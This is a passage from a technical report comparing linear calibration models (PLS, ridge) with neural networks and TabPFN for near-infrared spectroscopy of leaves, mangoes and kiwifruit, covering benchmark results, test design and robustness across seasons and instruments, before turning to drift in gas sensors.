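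Calibration is usually a simpler problem than quantum chemistry, because the Beer–Lambert law already gives an approximately linear relationship and chemists know some of the ways real samples depart from it. There is also far less data. One public dataset for training chemistry networks holds 1.58 million computed configurations of atoms, while a fruit laboratory may have a few hundred samples, each of which someone had to cut up and measure. Even if the true relationship between a spectrum and sugar content is too complicated for PLS, a network may not be able to learn it from so few samples.

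## The size of the accuracy gap in near-infrared spectroscopy

Published comparisons of linear models with neural networks on near-infrared spectra give very different estimates of the accuracy gap, partly because researchers put different amounts of effort into the linear model. To measure nitrogen in rapeseed leaves, one team used a deep network and another used linear methods on the same spectra, and both reached the same test error.

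### Nitrogen in rapeseed leaves

Yu, Lu and Liu published the data in 2018. They picked leaves between February and April 2016 from eight plots in one Chinese field, some unfertilised and others given up to 300 kg of nitrogen per hectare. A camera recorded each leaf's reflectance at 512 wavelengths from 380 nm to just over 1000 nm. The reference nitrogen values came from the Kjeldahl method, a standard chemical analysis. The team calibrated the models on 128 leaves and tested them on 64. Nitrogen made up about 4.6% of the average leaf. The RMSEP was 0.38 percentage points for PLS and 0.31 for a deep network.

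Mishra, Roger and Rutledge (2021), in *A short note on achieving similar performance to deep learning*, suspected that the comparison was unfair to PLS, because Yu and colleagues had fitted it to raw spectra without any signal correction. They reanalysed the same leaves with two linear methods, SPORT and PORTO, which combine several versions of each spectrum. Their versions were the raw reflectance, its second derivative, and two normalised forms, one of them SNV. SPORT takes the versions in order:

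1. Fit PLS to the first version and keep a few components.
2. Remove from the next version everything that the scores so far already account for.
3. Fit PLS to what is left, with the unexplained part of the nitrogen content as the target.
4. Repeat for the remaining versions and add up the contributions.

A version may contribute no components. PORTO instead looks first for components shared by the versions, then for components found in only one.

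Both methods had an RMSEP of 0.31, the same as the deep network. SPORT took four components from the raw reflectance, three from the second derivative and none from the normalised spectra. Mishra and colleagues think normalising removed useful information, because how a leaf scatters light depends on its internal structure, which seems to vary with nitrogen.

A second derivative is a fixed weighted sum of neighbouring points, so the finished SPORT model is still linear in the raw spectrum. In principle, plain PLS could have produced the same coefficients. The network's lead on these leaves therefore did not require a nonlinear model, only a better linear one than PLS had produced from the raw spectra.

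The coefficients of the SPORT model also make botanical sense. Chlorophyll absorbs red light most strongly near 680 nm. At longer wavelengths, a leaf's reflectance climbs steeply. This climb, called the red edge, lies around 715 nm and shifts with the amount of chlorophyll. The coefficients for the raw reflectance have peaks at 530 nm, where leaves look green, and at 695 nm, and troughs at 661 and 716 nm. Mishra and colleagues read this pattern as a response to the depth of the chlorophyll band and the position of the red edge. The coefficients for the second derivative are positive near 680 and 720 nm and negative near 705 nm, so the model responds to how sharply the spectrum bends at the foot of the red edge.

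So the model largely estimates nitrogen through chlorophyll, which the error figures alone would not show. An agronomist who knows this can expect the model to give too low a nitrogen reading for a leaf that is yellow for a reason other than low nitrogen, such as a lack of iron.

The study is small, and its leaves came from one field in one spring. With 64 test leaves and roughly normal errors, an RMSEP of 0.31 has a standard error of about 0.03. The network also had more spectra to learn from. Yu and colleagues first trained part of it, without nitrogen values, on 800 spectra from each of the 192 leaves (153,600 in all), while the linear methods used one average spectrum per leaf. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks have outperformed even SPORT on larger datasets.

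### A benchmark of 66 datasets

Reiter, Cornet and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data*, using 66 datasets on materials such as soil, manure, milk, beer, diesel, tablets and leaves. The target is a number in 54 of the datasets and a class in the other 12. The median regression dataset has 402 samples and 1,003 wavelengths. They kept a dataset's own test set if it had one. Otherwise they split the data with SPXY, which picks calibration samples that lie far apart in their spectra and reference values. The test samples then tend to lie between calibration samples, which makes the test easier than many real uses.

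They compared PLS and a CNN with three other models. CatBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. TabPFN is a large pretrained network that the next part of this section describes. Ridge regression is a linear model that chooses its coefficients to minimise

‖*y* − X*b*‖² + λ‖*b*‖²

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large coefficients. The solution is *b* = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ*y*, where I is the identity matrix. Adding λI makes the matrix invertible even with more wavelengths than samples, where ordinary least squares failed. It also stabilises the coefficients of collinear inputs. In the earlier example with two nearly identical inputs, the coefficients 10.3 and −6.92 add up to 3.38, and their squares add up to 154. Two coefficients of 1.69 have the same sum, but their squares add up to only 5.7, so the penalty strongly favours them. Ridge gives one coefficient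 per wavelength, as PLS does.

Each model except the raw version of TabPFN went through a search for the best signal correction, using only the calibration samples. The linear models had the largest search. The table shows how many fits each search required per dataset and the model's average rank in regression, where 1 is best.

| Model | Fits in the search | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, optimised correction | 90 | 1.80 |
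| Ridge | 5,400 | 3.08 |
| CatBoost | 90 | 3.65 |
| TabPFN, raw spectra | none | 3.88 |
| PLS | 5,400 | 4.05 |
| CNN | 2,700 | 4.55 |

Optimised TabPFN ranked significantly better than PLS (*p* = 0.002), the CNN, CatBoost and raw TabPFN, but not significantly better than ridge (*p* = 0.15). No other pair differed significantly, so the ranks do not show that ridge is better than PLS or that PLS is better than the CNN.

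The lack of a significant difference between optimised TabPFN and ridge is weak evidence that they are equally accurate. Several datasets share the same spectra, so Reiter and colleagues grouped them into databases and ranked the models once per database. Optimised TabPFN had the lower error in 18 databases and ridge in 4. A sign test on those counts gives *p* = 0.004, uncorrected for the fifteen pairs of models in the study. The grouping also averages errors in different units, so the target with the largest numbers dominates its database's average.

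Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. Optimised TabPFN had a lower error than PLS on 41 of 54 datasets, with a median reduction of about 11%. It had a lower error than ridge on 42 of 54, with a median reduction of about 7%. The CNN could be trained on only 49 datasets and had a lower error than PLS on 23 of them.

Results on individual datasets vary widely around the medians. On each of three diesel datasets, where the target is a boiling point, ridge had the lowest error and the CNN's error was about three times as large. Diesel is a clear liquid that scatters little light, so the Beer–Lambert law probably holds better for it than for leaves or flour. On a rapeseed dataset with 1,220 training samples, by contrast, the errors for nitrogen were 0.273 for PLS, 0.268 for ridge, 0.228 for the CNN and 0.175 for optimised TabPFN. PLS was well behind TabPFN even with signal correction.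 Outliers explain some of the gap. In a second version of the dataset with 15 fewer training samples, the PLS error was 0.238, while TabPFN's barely changed, at 0.177.

Reiter and colleagues also looked at unusual test samples. In 48 of the regression datasets, some test spectra lay far from the calibration spectra. On these samples, optimised TabPFN still had the best average rank, but its lead shrank, while PLS's rank improved slightly. In 23 datasets, some test samples had reference values outside the training range. On those samples, all the other models performed less well relative to PLS, with TabPFN and ridge declining least. This result is tentative because most of those datasets had only one to three such samples.

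### How TabPFN predicts from a small table

The previous section ended with the objection that a network may not be able to learn from a few hundred samples. TabPFN largely avoids this problem because it does most of its learning beforehand, on artificial data. According to Reiter and colleagues, its developers trained it on around 100 million synthetic tables. Training repeats these steps:

1. Generate a random rule that links some variables to a target.
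2. Use the rule to produce a table of samples, and hide the target values of some of them.
3. Have the network predict the hidden values from the rest of the table.
4. Adjust the network's weights to improve the predictions.

After enough tables, the network has acquired a general procedure for turning a small table into predictions. To use it on spectra, an analyst enters the calibration spectra with their reference values, along with the new spectra. The network's weights stay fixed. In each layer, the network compares the new sample with the calibration samples and draws more on those it treats as relevant. The output is a probability for each range of target values, which approximates

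*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, φ) *p*(φ | *D*) dφ

Here *x* is the new spectrum, *D* is the calibration set and φ is a rule. The formula averages the predictions of all the rules that the training procedure might have generated, giving more weight to those that fit the calibration data. Reiter and colleagues used a form of version 2.5 that its developers had also fine-tuned on real tables.

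TabPFN's predictions are still hard to follow. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, call such models "fundamentally opaque", and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes researchers' understanding of TabPFN's internal computations as very limited. A chemist can compare a PLS model's coefficients with a spectrum, but TabPFN produces no such coefficients for a calibration, and its weights are the same whether the samples are milk or diesel.

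TabPFN's accuracy lead is the strongest evidence in near-infrared spectroscopy for accepting an opaque model. It holds across many materials and at the sample sizes laboratories typically have. Careless baselines cannot explain the lead, because the searches for PLS and ridge each included 60 times as many fits as TabPFN's. The objection that Mishra and colleagues raised in the rapeseed case therefore does not apply in its original form.

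The result still depended partly on chemists' knowledge of how to correct the signal. Without correction, TabPFN ranked close to PLS. For the amylose content of rice, its error was 4.5 on raw spectra and 1.6 after correction, compared with 1.9 for PLS. Smoothing and derivatives usually improved TabPFN's results most. The synthetic tables it was trained on have no equivalent of neighbouring wavelengths, which may be why it needs these corrections.

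Later work supports this. Versions 3 and 3.5 are the latest, according to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026). In *Local subspace encoding for spectral prediction*, Beurier, Reiter and colleagues (2026) tested them on 35 tasks against a PLS model with automatically selected signal correction. On raw spectra, the median error of version 3 was 0.97 times that of PLS, about the same as the 0.98 for a similar ridge model. They then cut each spectrum into windows of 64 or 128 wavelengths and summarised each window in two or four numbers. This reduced the ratio to 0.84 for version 3, and from 0.92 to 0.87 for version 3.5. The models had unequal tuning budgets, and the tests did not include new instruments or measurement campaigns.

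It may be possible to make part of such a network interpretable. Miftachov and colleagues replaced the last layer with one that computes each prediction as a weighted average of the training labels, with weights that can be inspected. On 55 general tabular datasets, the modified models performed about as well as the originals. In a calibration, the weights would show which training samples a prediction relied on, but the layers that set the weights would remain opaque.

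### When convolutional networks overtake PLS

A CNN that starts from arbitrary weights has to learn everything from the calibration set, so its accuracy depends heavily on the number of samples. Passos and Mishra measured this in *Deep Tutti Frutti*, using 2,397 spectra of apples, kiwis, mangoes and pears to predict dry matter, the percentage of the fruit that is not water. Their best CNN had an error of 0.605 percentage points, compared with 0.892 for PLS. When they varied the size of the training set, the CNNs began to outperform PLS at around 500 samples. Passos's 2025 slides on the same work, *Exploring CNN architectures for NIR based chemometric tasks*, give a threshold of 400 to 500.

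The results of Reiter and colleagues fit this figure well. Their CNN had a lower error than PLS on 13 of the 15 datasets with more than 500 training samples, but on only 10 of the 34 smaller ones. The 15 larger datasets come from seven databases, so they are not 15 independent tests. Optimised TabPFN was more accurate than the CNN on 12 of these 15.

Testing five hundred samples takes a lot of laboratory work. Wohlers (2026), in *Furthering Deep Learning in Near-Infrared Spectroscopy for Fruit Quality Assessment*, reports that kiwifruit growers in New Zealand destructively test at least 200 fruit before harvest, and describes even that as time-consuming. Wohlers also notes that a PLS model has one main setting, the number of components, while a small change in a neural network's learning rate can greatly alter its performance.

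The fruit study also shows that much of a network's lead can come from a poorly matched linear model. One PLS model had to serve four kinds of fruit. Passos and Mishra also tried locally weighted PLS, which fits a separate linear model for each new spectrum and gives most weight to similar calibration samples. Its error of 0.687 closed about 70% of the gap between PLS and the CNN. Passos reports that the CNN trained on all the fruit was more accurate than separate PLS models for each fruit on three of the four. In a follow-up, *Deep tutti-frutti II* (2025), the CNNs relied on essentially the same spectral bands as PLS, so their advantage seems to lie in how they combine the bands.

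### How reference error hides part of a gap

As described earlier, errors in the reference values make differences between models look smaller. If these errors are independent of the model's own, the squares add up:

observed error² = model's true error² + reference error²

Neither published rapeseed comparison gives the error of the Kjeldahl values. As an illustration only, suppose it was 0.20 percentage points. The observed errors of 0.38 and 0.31 would then imply true errors of √(0.38² − 0.20²) = 0.32 and √(0.31² − 0.20²) = 0.24. The better models would have reduced the true error by about 27%, although the observed error fell by only 18%.

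The result depends heavily on the assumed reference error. If that error were 0.30, the true errors would be 0.23 and 0.08, and the better models would be about three times as accurate. A laboratory can estimate its reference error by analysing some samples twice. By the same reasoning, TabPFN's median reductions of 11% and 7% probably understate its advantage in true error, by an amount that varies between datasets.

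A larger true gap in accuracy does not always matter to the user. Nitrogen content in the rapeseed leaves had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so even the plain PLS model could distinguish well-fertilised plants from nitrogen-starved ones.

### What a fair baseline requires

The rapeseed case, in which signal correction closed the gap, is probably not typical. In *Reframing preprocessing selection as model-internal calibration in near-infrared spectroscopy*, Beurier, Reiter and colleagues (2026) searched 600 combinations of corrections for PLS on each dataset. They also built a PLS model that selects among nine simple corrections during fitting. On 32 regression tasks, this model's median error was 0.990 times that of the full search and 0.991 times that of a default PLS model. So neither way of choosing a correction improved much on default PLS for a typical task.

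A very large search can even mislead. With only a few hundred samples, one of 600 combinations may look best in cross-validation by luck, which makes the model appear more accurate than it is. The smaller choice also took one to two seconds in place of about twelve minutes. It has an advantage for interpretation too. A derivative multiplies the spectrum *x* by a fixed matrix A, and a model with coefficients *b* on the corrected spectrum gives

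*b* · (A*x*) = (Aᵀ*b*) · *x*

Aᵀ*b* contains the coefficients for the original wavelengths, so the chemist no longer has to interpret coefficients for slopes or curvatures. This does not work for SNV, because its scaling differs from spectrum to spectrum.

Any such comparison should include ridge as well as PLS. A ridge model that blended several corrections had a median error 0.966 times that of ridge after a full search. If that carried over to the benchmark of 54 regression datasets, it would close about half of TabPFN's 7% lead. Analysts should also remove obvious outliers before fitting a linear model, and use local or separate models when the samples fall into distinct groups. A fair comparison also requires a well-trained network. Reiter and colleagues trained their CNN without artificially varied spectra, a common aid for small datasets, and expect that more tuning would have improved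 it.

A strong baseline is of limited use if the test is too easy. One database in the benchmark covers 470 leaves from forest trees at three sites, and the models predict each leaf's respiration rate in the dark. Reiter and colleagues tested the models on leaves selected with SPXY, and also on each site in turn after training on the other two.

| Test leaves | PLS | Ridge | CNN | TabPFN, optimised |
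|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by SPXY | 0.179 | 0.174 | 0.189 | 0.166 |
| Site CB | 0.249 | 0.237 | 0.329 | 0.277 |
| Site GT | 0.261 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.284 |
| Site XSBN | 0.316 | 0.263 | 0.280 | 0.256 |

TabPFN had the lowest error on the SPXY selection, but at two of the three unseen sites it did worse than both linear models. Linear models are not always more accurate in blocked tests, though. When whole species were held out for leaf chlorophyll, the error was 65 for PLS, 64 for ridge, 49 for TabPFN and 27 for the CNN.

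## Mango dry matter across seasons and instruments

The tests on forest leaves covered only three sites. Researchers have tested models on mangoes for much longer, using a public dataset that now spans seven harvest seasons and 31 spectrometers. A CNN had a lower error than PLS on the first two seasons held out for testing, but PLS was clearly more accurate on the two most recent seasons.

### Why growers measure dry matter

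Growers dry a sample of fruit in an oven to measure its dry matter, the percentage of fresh weight that remains. A ripe mango is 79 to 83% water and about 15% sugar, according to figures collected by Wohlers. An unripe fruit stores much of its future sugar as starch, which a sugar test on the juice misses. Dry matter includes the starch, so at harvest it indicates how sweet the fruit will be when ripe. *Augmenting NIR Spectra in Deep Regression to Improve Calibration* (Wohlers, McGlone and colleagues, 2023) gives a recommended minimum of 14% dry matter for mangoes at harvest. Growers who pick too early get fruit that never becomes sweet. Drying destroys the fruit, so growers can only test a sample this way, while a handheld spectrometer can check fruit still on the tree.

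### Inferring dry matter from water

Most of the mango studies used the F-750, a handheld spectrometer from the US company Felix Instruments. It shines light into the fruit and records the light that returns after passing through the flesh. Analysts often keep only the wavelengths from 684 to 990 nm, 103 in total, spaced 3 nm apart.

The water band near 970 nm dominates this range. Dry matter is a mixture of sugars, starch, fibre and other substances with no single absorption band, but a model can infer it from water because the two always add up to 100%. A rise in dry matter from 14 to 16% lowers water only from 86 to 84%, a relative drop of 2.3%. By the Beer–Lambert law, a light path about 2.4% longer would cancel this difference, and the path varies with the structure of the flesh. The height of the water band alone therefore predicts dry matter poorly, and a good model also has to use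 the band's shape or compare the band with other parts of the spectrum.

Temperature also alters that shape. *Achieving robustness to temperature change of a NIRS-PLSR model for intact mango* (Sun, Subedi and Walsh, 2020) compares several ways of correcting for it.

As with the rapeseed leaves, scattering can help a model, because hard fruit scatters more light than soft fruit. When Mishra, Rutledge and colleagues (2021) removed scattering with SNV in *Chemometric pre-processing can negatively affect the performance of near-infrared spectroscopy models*, the error rose from 0.87 to 0.97 percentage points for PLS and from 0.76 to 0.81 for a CNN. A model that uses scattering depends on ripeness and dry matter being related as they were in the training fruit, and a different season or storage method could change that relationship.

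The PLS coefficients in that study show how hard a readable model can be to interpret. More water means less dry matter, so a chemist would expect negative coefficients at 760 and 975 nm, where water absorbs. On uncorrected spectra, however, the coefficient at 975 nm is positive. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the model is responding to scattering, which raises the apparent absorbance. After one scatter correction, both coefficients are negative.

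They also compared the PLS weights with the average output of the CNN's filters. The PLS weights were largest at 920 nm, where carbon–hydrogen bonds absorb, while the CNN's filters responded most near 960 nm, in the water band. They suggest that the CNN performed better on a new season because moisture is a more general sign of dry matter than the substances that absorb at 920 nm. The filters' average output is weak evidence for this, since later layers can amplify or suppress any part of it.

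### A fourth season on one instrument

Anderson, Walsh and colleagues (2020) collected the original data from 4,675 mangoes of ten cultivars, grown in two Australian regions. They scanned most fruit more than once with a single F-750, which produced 11,691 spectra. In a 2021 follow-up, *Achieving robustness across season, location and cultivar for a NIRS model*, they used a blocked test that held out a whole season, training models on 10,243 spectra from 2015 to 2017 and testing them on 1,448 from 2018. Most later studies kept this split.

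Jeremy Walsh's slides on the Central Queensland University thesis *Deep Learning in Estimation of Fruit Attributes Using Near Infrared Spectroscopy* list the published results for mango dry matter. PLS had an RMSEP of 1.01% of fresh weight. A shallow neural network, with few layers and no sliding filters, reached 0.89%, and a CNN by Mishra and Passos reached 0.79%. Because the teams had removed different outliers and corrected the spectra differently, Walsh, Neupane and Li (2024) compared the three kinds of model on the same data in *Evaluation of 1D convolutional neural network in estimation of mango dry matter*. Their best CNN reached 0.77%.

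The difference matters for fruit near the harvest threshold. If errors are roughly normal with no systematic offset, the PLS model would predict less than 14% for a mango with 15% dry matter about 16% of the time, and the CNN would do so about 10% of the time.

Much of the CNN's lead came from chemists' corrections to the spectra. When Walsh and colleagues gave it only second-derivative spectra, it did only slightly better than the shallow network. It did best when given several corrected versions of each spectrum together. Simpler nonlinear methods also closed much of the gap. Using second derivatives and a wider range of wavelengths, Wohlers reached 0.87 with a support vector machine, an older method that predicts from a spectrum's similarity to selected training samples.

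Removing outliers also affected the comparison. Mishra and colleagues dropped 163 of the 1,448 test spectra, and the CNN's lead over PLS was then only 13%, compared with the 24% gap between 0.77 and 1.01. They also used a narrower range of wavelengths, so the outliers may not explain all of the difference. But they identified the outliers with statistics from a PLS model, so they removed the spectra that PLS describes least well. A packhouse would still have to grade those fruit, or at least recognize that it should not trust their readings.

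### The next season and its offset

Walsh and colleagues then tested the models on one more season. All three did worse than before. The CNN was the most accurate, with an error of 1.18, compared with 1.87 for PLS and 2.62 for the shallow network.

They also reported each model's bias, which is its average error. A model with a large bias reads consistently too high or too low. The bias and the remaining spread of the errors, *s*, combine as

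RMSEP² = bias² + *s*²

so anyone can calculate what the error would be without the offset:

| Model | RMSEP | Bias | Error without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.18 | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| PLS | 1.87 | 1.56 | 1.03 |
| Shallow network | 2.62 | 2.36 | 1.14 |

With the offset removed, PLS would have been the most accurate of the three. Its remaining error of 1.03 is about the same as its total error on the 2018 season, while the CNN's remaining error is about 50% higher than its 2018 total of 0.77.

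The linear form of PLS may explain this. Suppose a new season or a new lamp shifts the absorbance at wavelength *j* by the same amount δ*ⱼ* in every fruit. A PLS model with coefficients *bⱼ* then changes each prediction by

*b*₁δ₁ + *b*₂δ₂ + … + *bₙ*δ*ₙ*

This sum does not depend on the fruit, so a constant shift in the spectra produces a constant error in the readings. This is still true if the chemist takes derivatives first, because derivatives are also linear. In a network, the same shift can affect each fruit differently, and then subtracting a constant would not fully correct the error.

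A grower can correct the PLS offset by drying 20 fruit and comparing the results with the meter's readings. This would estimate the offset to within about 1.03/√20, or 0.23 points, and reduce the expected error to about 1.06, making PLS the better choice. Without that check, the CNN would be safer, because if the PLS offset were upward, fruit with only 12.5% dry matter would pass a limit of 14%.

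### Thirty-one instruments

Data from a single spectrometer cannot show how a model performs on other spectrometers. Walsh (2024) assembled more than 85,000 spectra from many instruments for the thesis, and Anderson, Walsh and colleagues (2024) made them public in *Mango DMC and NIR spectra*. The spectra share only 10,560 reference values, an average of eight spectra per oven measurement, so the dataset contains far less independent information than its size suggests.

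Walsh first trained the models on more than 55,000 spectra from three seasons and 21 instruments. The validation set had 12,539 spectra from the next two seasons and 25 instruments, eight of which were not in the training set. With the settings that had worked best on the single-instrument data, the errors were 1.19 for PLS, 0.94 for the shallow network and 1.24 for the CNN.

Walsh then tuned the models, and an automatic search over signal corrections, wavelengths and network settings reduced the CNN's error to 0.93. Changing the CNN's architecture improved its fit to the training data but raised the validation error slightly, to 0.96. After tuning, the PLS error was 1.19. The CNN therefore beat PLS on the validation seasons only after tuning, and its score there was no longer a test on unseen data.

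For the final test, Walsh retrained the tuned models on all five seasons and applied them to fruit from the following two. The order reversed:

| Test seasons | PLS | Shallow network | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, one instrument | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| One further season | 1.87 | 2.62 | 1.18 |
| Two validation seasons, 25 instruments, after tuning | 1.19 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two final seasons | 0.93 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

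Walsh concludes that both networks were overfitted and that the final seasons contained variation that even this large training set lacked. Overfitting to the validation seasons explains the CNN's result well, but it explains the shallow network's less completely, because that network had beaten PLS on those seasons before any tuning on the new data. The final seasons also cannot simply have been harder to predict, since the PLS error fell.

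Skin colour is one possible cause of the networks' errors. The search selected a range of 402 to 990 nm for the CNN, which includes most visible light, while earlier PLS work on mangoes started at 684 nm. Colour changes as a fruit matures, so it helps to predict dry matter, but it also differs between cultivars and may differ between seasons. Retraining the CNN without visible wavelengths would test this. The thesis abstract and slides do not report the bias for the final test, so part of the error could also be an offset that can be corrected by drying a few fruit and measuring their dry matter.

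These errors are less precise than they look from the thousands of spectra, because fruit from the same season share weather and many other conditions. The number of test seasons matters more for judging which model will do better next year. The four rows of the table include at most six, and two of those were also used for tuning.

### Moving a model to another instrument

Two spectrometers of the same type can give different spectra for the same fruit because their lamps, detectors and optics differ slightly. Calibration transfer means making a model built on one instrument work on another. Chemists often do this by measuring the same samples on both instruments and calculating a correction. Mishra and Passos (2021), in *Deep chemometrics*, did not have access to the Australian spectrometer, so they adapted the model with new fruit instead.

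The study used 540 Brazilian mangoes of two cultivars, which were bought in the Netherlands, stored at three temperatures to vary their ripeness, and scanned with another F-750. Removing outliers left 510. The old CNN, trained on the 2015 to 2017 seasons, had an error of 1.05 on these fruit, up from 0.79 on the 2018 season. The old PLS model had an error of only 0.75 on the same fruit. The instrument, harvest year, country and storage had all changed at once, so the study cannot show which of them raised the CNN's error.

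Mishra and Passos suspected that they had tuned the old network badly, because they had chosen its settings using a random part of the training seasons. They tried the 210 combinations of settings again, this time tuning on the whole 2018 season, and shortlisted three. On the new fruit, these had errors of 1.05, 0.81 and 0.62. A PLS model refitted to all four seasons had an error of 0.68.

They continued with the best of the three, but could identify it only from its error on the new fruit. Someone choosing among them beforehand would have had a one-in-three chance of beating PLS. The networks with errors of 0.81 and 0.62 differed only in batch size, the number of spectra processed in training before each adjustment of the weights.

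Finally, they updated the chosen network by continuing its training on 60% of the new fruit, about 300, and tested it on the other 40%. The updated CNN had the lowest error:

| Model | RMSEP on the remaining new fruit |
|---|---|
| Updated CNN | 0.518 |
| PLS built only on the new fruit | 0.598 |
| PLS built on old and new data together | 0.663 |

The combined PLS model was a weak baseline because the 300 new spectra made up less than 3% of its training data and could hardly change its coefficients. Giving them more weight, or correcting only the old model's offset, would have made the comparison fairer. PLS built on the new fruit alone is a better baseline, and the CNN's error was 13% lower than that model's. With about 200 test fruit, each error has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the CNN is probably more accurate, but by an uncertain amount. The test fruit also came from the same purchase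 as the fruit used for the update, so the result may not hold for the next shipment.

The update does seem practical. The improvement levelled off at about 150 fruit, fewer than New Zealand's kiwifruit growers already test before harvest.

### Whether test design determines the ranking

Passos argues that the choice of test can decide whether a network or PLS comes out ahead, and the same argument applies to tuning. An analyst who chooses a network's settings by testing them on fruit from the same orchard and week as the training set tends to pick settings that rely on whatever those fruit have in common. PLS has fewer settings, so the analyst has fewer chances to choose badly. In this view, PLS sometimes predicts better after a change of season or instrument because the analyst tuned the network for the wrong task, not because networks are inherently worse.

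Passos therefore recommends tuning a network's settings on whole seasons, batches or instruments that are absent from training. Dirks and Poole (2022) studied this on the mango data in *Automatic Neural Network Hyperparameter Optimization for Extrapolation* by varying which samples they used for tuning. According to Passos, validating on later periods led to different architectures than validating on random splits did.

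The newest results on the original dataset allow a rough check of the argument. Passos (2026), in *Using Data-Derived Priors to Guide CNN Architecture Design for NIR Chemometrics*, divided each of the four seasons into its own training and test set, so the models never had to cross from one season to another. A small CNN with a single filter had a lower error than PLS in every season:

| Season | PLS | Small CNN |
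|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.687 | 0.677 |
| 3 | 0.683 | 0.599 |
| 4 | 0.745 | 0.631 |

CNNs seem to work better on mangoes than on most other materials, since PLS beat the same kind of network on 15 of the study's 25 tasks.

Season 4 is the 2018 season that earlier studies had used for testing. Models trained on about 1,100 spectra from that season predicted it more accurately than models trained on 10,243 spectra from the three previous seasons. The error was 0.745 instead of 1.01 for PLS, and 0.631 instead of 0.77 for the CNN. For PLS, predicting an unseen season increased the error about as much as using PLS instead of the best CNN.

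The CNN's lead was 15% within the season and 24% across seasons. The studies used different wavelengths and networks, so the comparison is loose, but it goes against any simple rule that random splits favour networks and blocked tests favour PLS. The thesis also casts doubt on the recommendation to tune on unseen seasons. Walsh did almost that, using two whole seasons and eight new instruments, and the networks still lost on the next two seasons. Tuning on unseen seasons removes one source of false confidence, but a search over many settings can still overfit to the two seasons used. Passos is right that the design of a test can change the ranking of models, and in the mango data the choice of season can change it too.

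### Readability or limited flexibility

The final seasons in the thesis and the first test on the Dutch instrument seem to support the claim that interpretable models are more robust. This might be because a chemist can read a model, notice that it relies on something fragile, and repair it before use. Or it might be only because simple models can fit fewer accidental patterns, whether or not anyone reads them. In the mango comparisons, analysts chose the number of PLS components by cross-validation or a similar procedure, and nobody reports having repaired a PLS model after reading its coefficients. Reading is therefore unlikely to explain why PLS did better.

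Experiments on kiwifruit by Wohlers and colleagues separate the two reasons more directly. They trained models at one of two New Zealand sites and tested them on devices at the other. On one of the unseen devices, a PLS model for soluble solids, which are mostly sugars, had an error of 1.27 degrees Brix with 12 components and 3.37 with 30. Both versions have one coefficient per wavelength and are equally easy to write down, but the more flexible one failed. For dry matter, though, going from 18 to 30 components did not make predictions on the same device worse.

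Black-box networks also differ in accuracy. On the mango data, Wohlers and colleagues found that a network with one convolutional layer beat PLS when they added artificial variation to its training spectra, while a deeper network did slightly worse than PLS. Flexibility alone does not predict the ranking either, since the shallow network in the study by Walsh and colleagues had a much larger error on the further season than the CNN did.

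A model's robustness also depends on how much variation its training data contain. Wohlers and colleagues tested this by simulating the differences between spectrometers:

1. Take 205 kiwifruit that several devices have each scanned, and subtract each fruit's average spectrum from its scans. This leaves the differences between devices, plus measurement error.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix Σ of these differences, which records how strongly each pair of wavelengths shifts together.
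3. Draw random spectra from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and add them to the training spectra. The reference values stay the same.

The network is then trained on many versions of each fruit's scan, as if many devices had taken them, and learns to predict the same dry matter for all of them. The table shows the dry matter errors on devices from the site not used for training.

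| Test device | PLS | Deep CNN | PLS, simulated variation | Deep CNN, simulated variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Puke 1 | 1.26 | 2.63 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| Te Puke 2 | 1.15 | 2.15 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Te Puke 3 | 1.48 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| Kerikeri 1 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Kerikeri 2 | 1.06 | 1.46 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

Without the simulated variation, the CNN was worse than PLS on every device. With it, the two were almost equal on four of the five. Both still did poorly on the third Te Puke device, whose spectra differed most from the others. However, the matrix Σ included earlier scans from the test devices. When Wohlers and colleagues left those out, the CNN's error on the first Te Puke device was 1.43, better than 2.63 but still worse than plain PLS. The method depends on shared measurements, which a manufacturer can get by scanning the same fruit on every meter it sells but a grower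 with one new meter may lack.

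## Gas and glucose models that learned the order of the measurements

The mango models became less accurate with a new season or spectrometer, but they still responded to something in the fruit. Other models have had excellent test results on signals that could not contain information about the quantity of interest. One linear classifier identified a gas before anyone had released it, and a PLS model, also linear, appeared to measure glucose in samples that had none. In both cases, the instrument's signal drifted over time and the target also followed a pattern in time, so a model could predict the target from the drift.

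### How a metal-oxide sensor responds to gas

A metal-oxide gas sensor is a small heated chip with a semiconductor coating, often tin dioxide. In clean air, oxygen sticks to the hot surface and takes electrons from the coating, which raises the coating's electrical resistance. Gases such as carbon monoxide react with that oxygen and return the electrons, so the resistance falls.

Many gases have this effect, so a single sensor can hardly distinguish methanol from butanol. Instrument makers combine several sensors with different coatings into an array. Each gas changes the sensors' resistances in a different pattern, and a classifier, a model that outputs a category, matches the pattern to a gas.

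The sensors are cheap and small, but they drift, meaning their response changes even when the gas does not. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, attribute drift mostly to chemical and physical changes at the sensor. The surface reorganises as it ages, and gases from earlier measurements bind to it, sometimes permanently. Humidity, temperature and pressure also alter the response. Because each sensor drifts differently, the pattern of an array's resistances in clean air can reveal roughly when a recording was made.

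### Sixteen months in a wind tunnel

In 2013, Vergara and colleagues published a dataset that became one of the field's standards. They mounted 72 sensors on nine boards in a wind tunnel 2.5 metres long and released ten gases, including ammonia, methane and carbon monoxide. They varied the distance from the source (six positions), the wind speed (three settings) and the voltage that heats the sensors (five settings), and repeated every combination 20 times, which produced 18,000 recordings over 16 months. Each recording lasted 260 seconds, with gas flowing from second 20 to second 200. A fan flushed the tunnel for two minutes before and after each recording.

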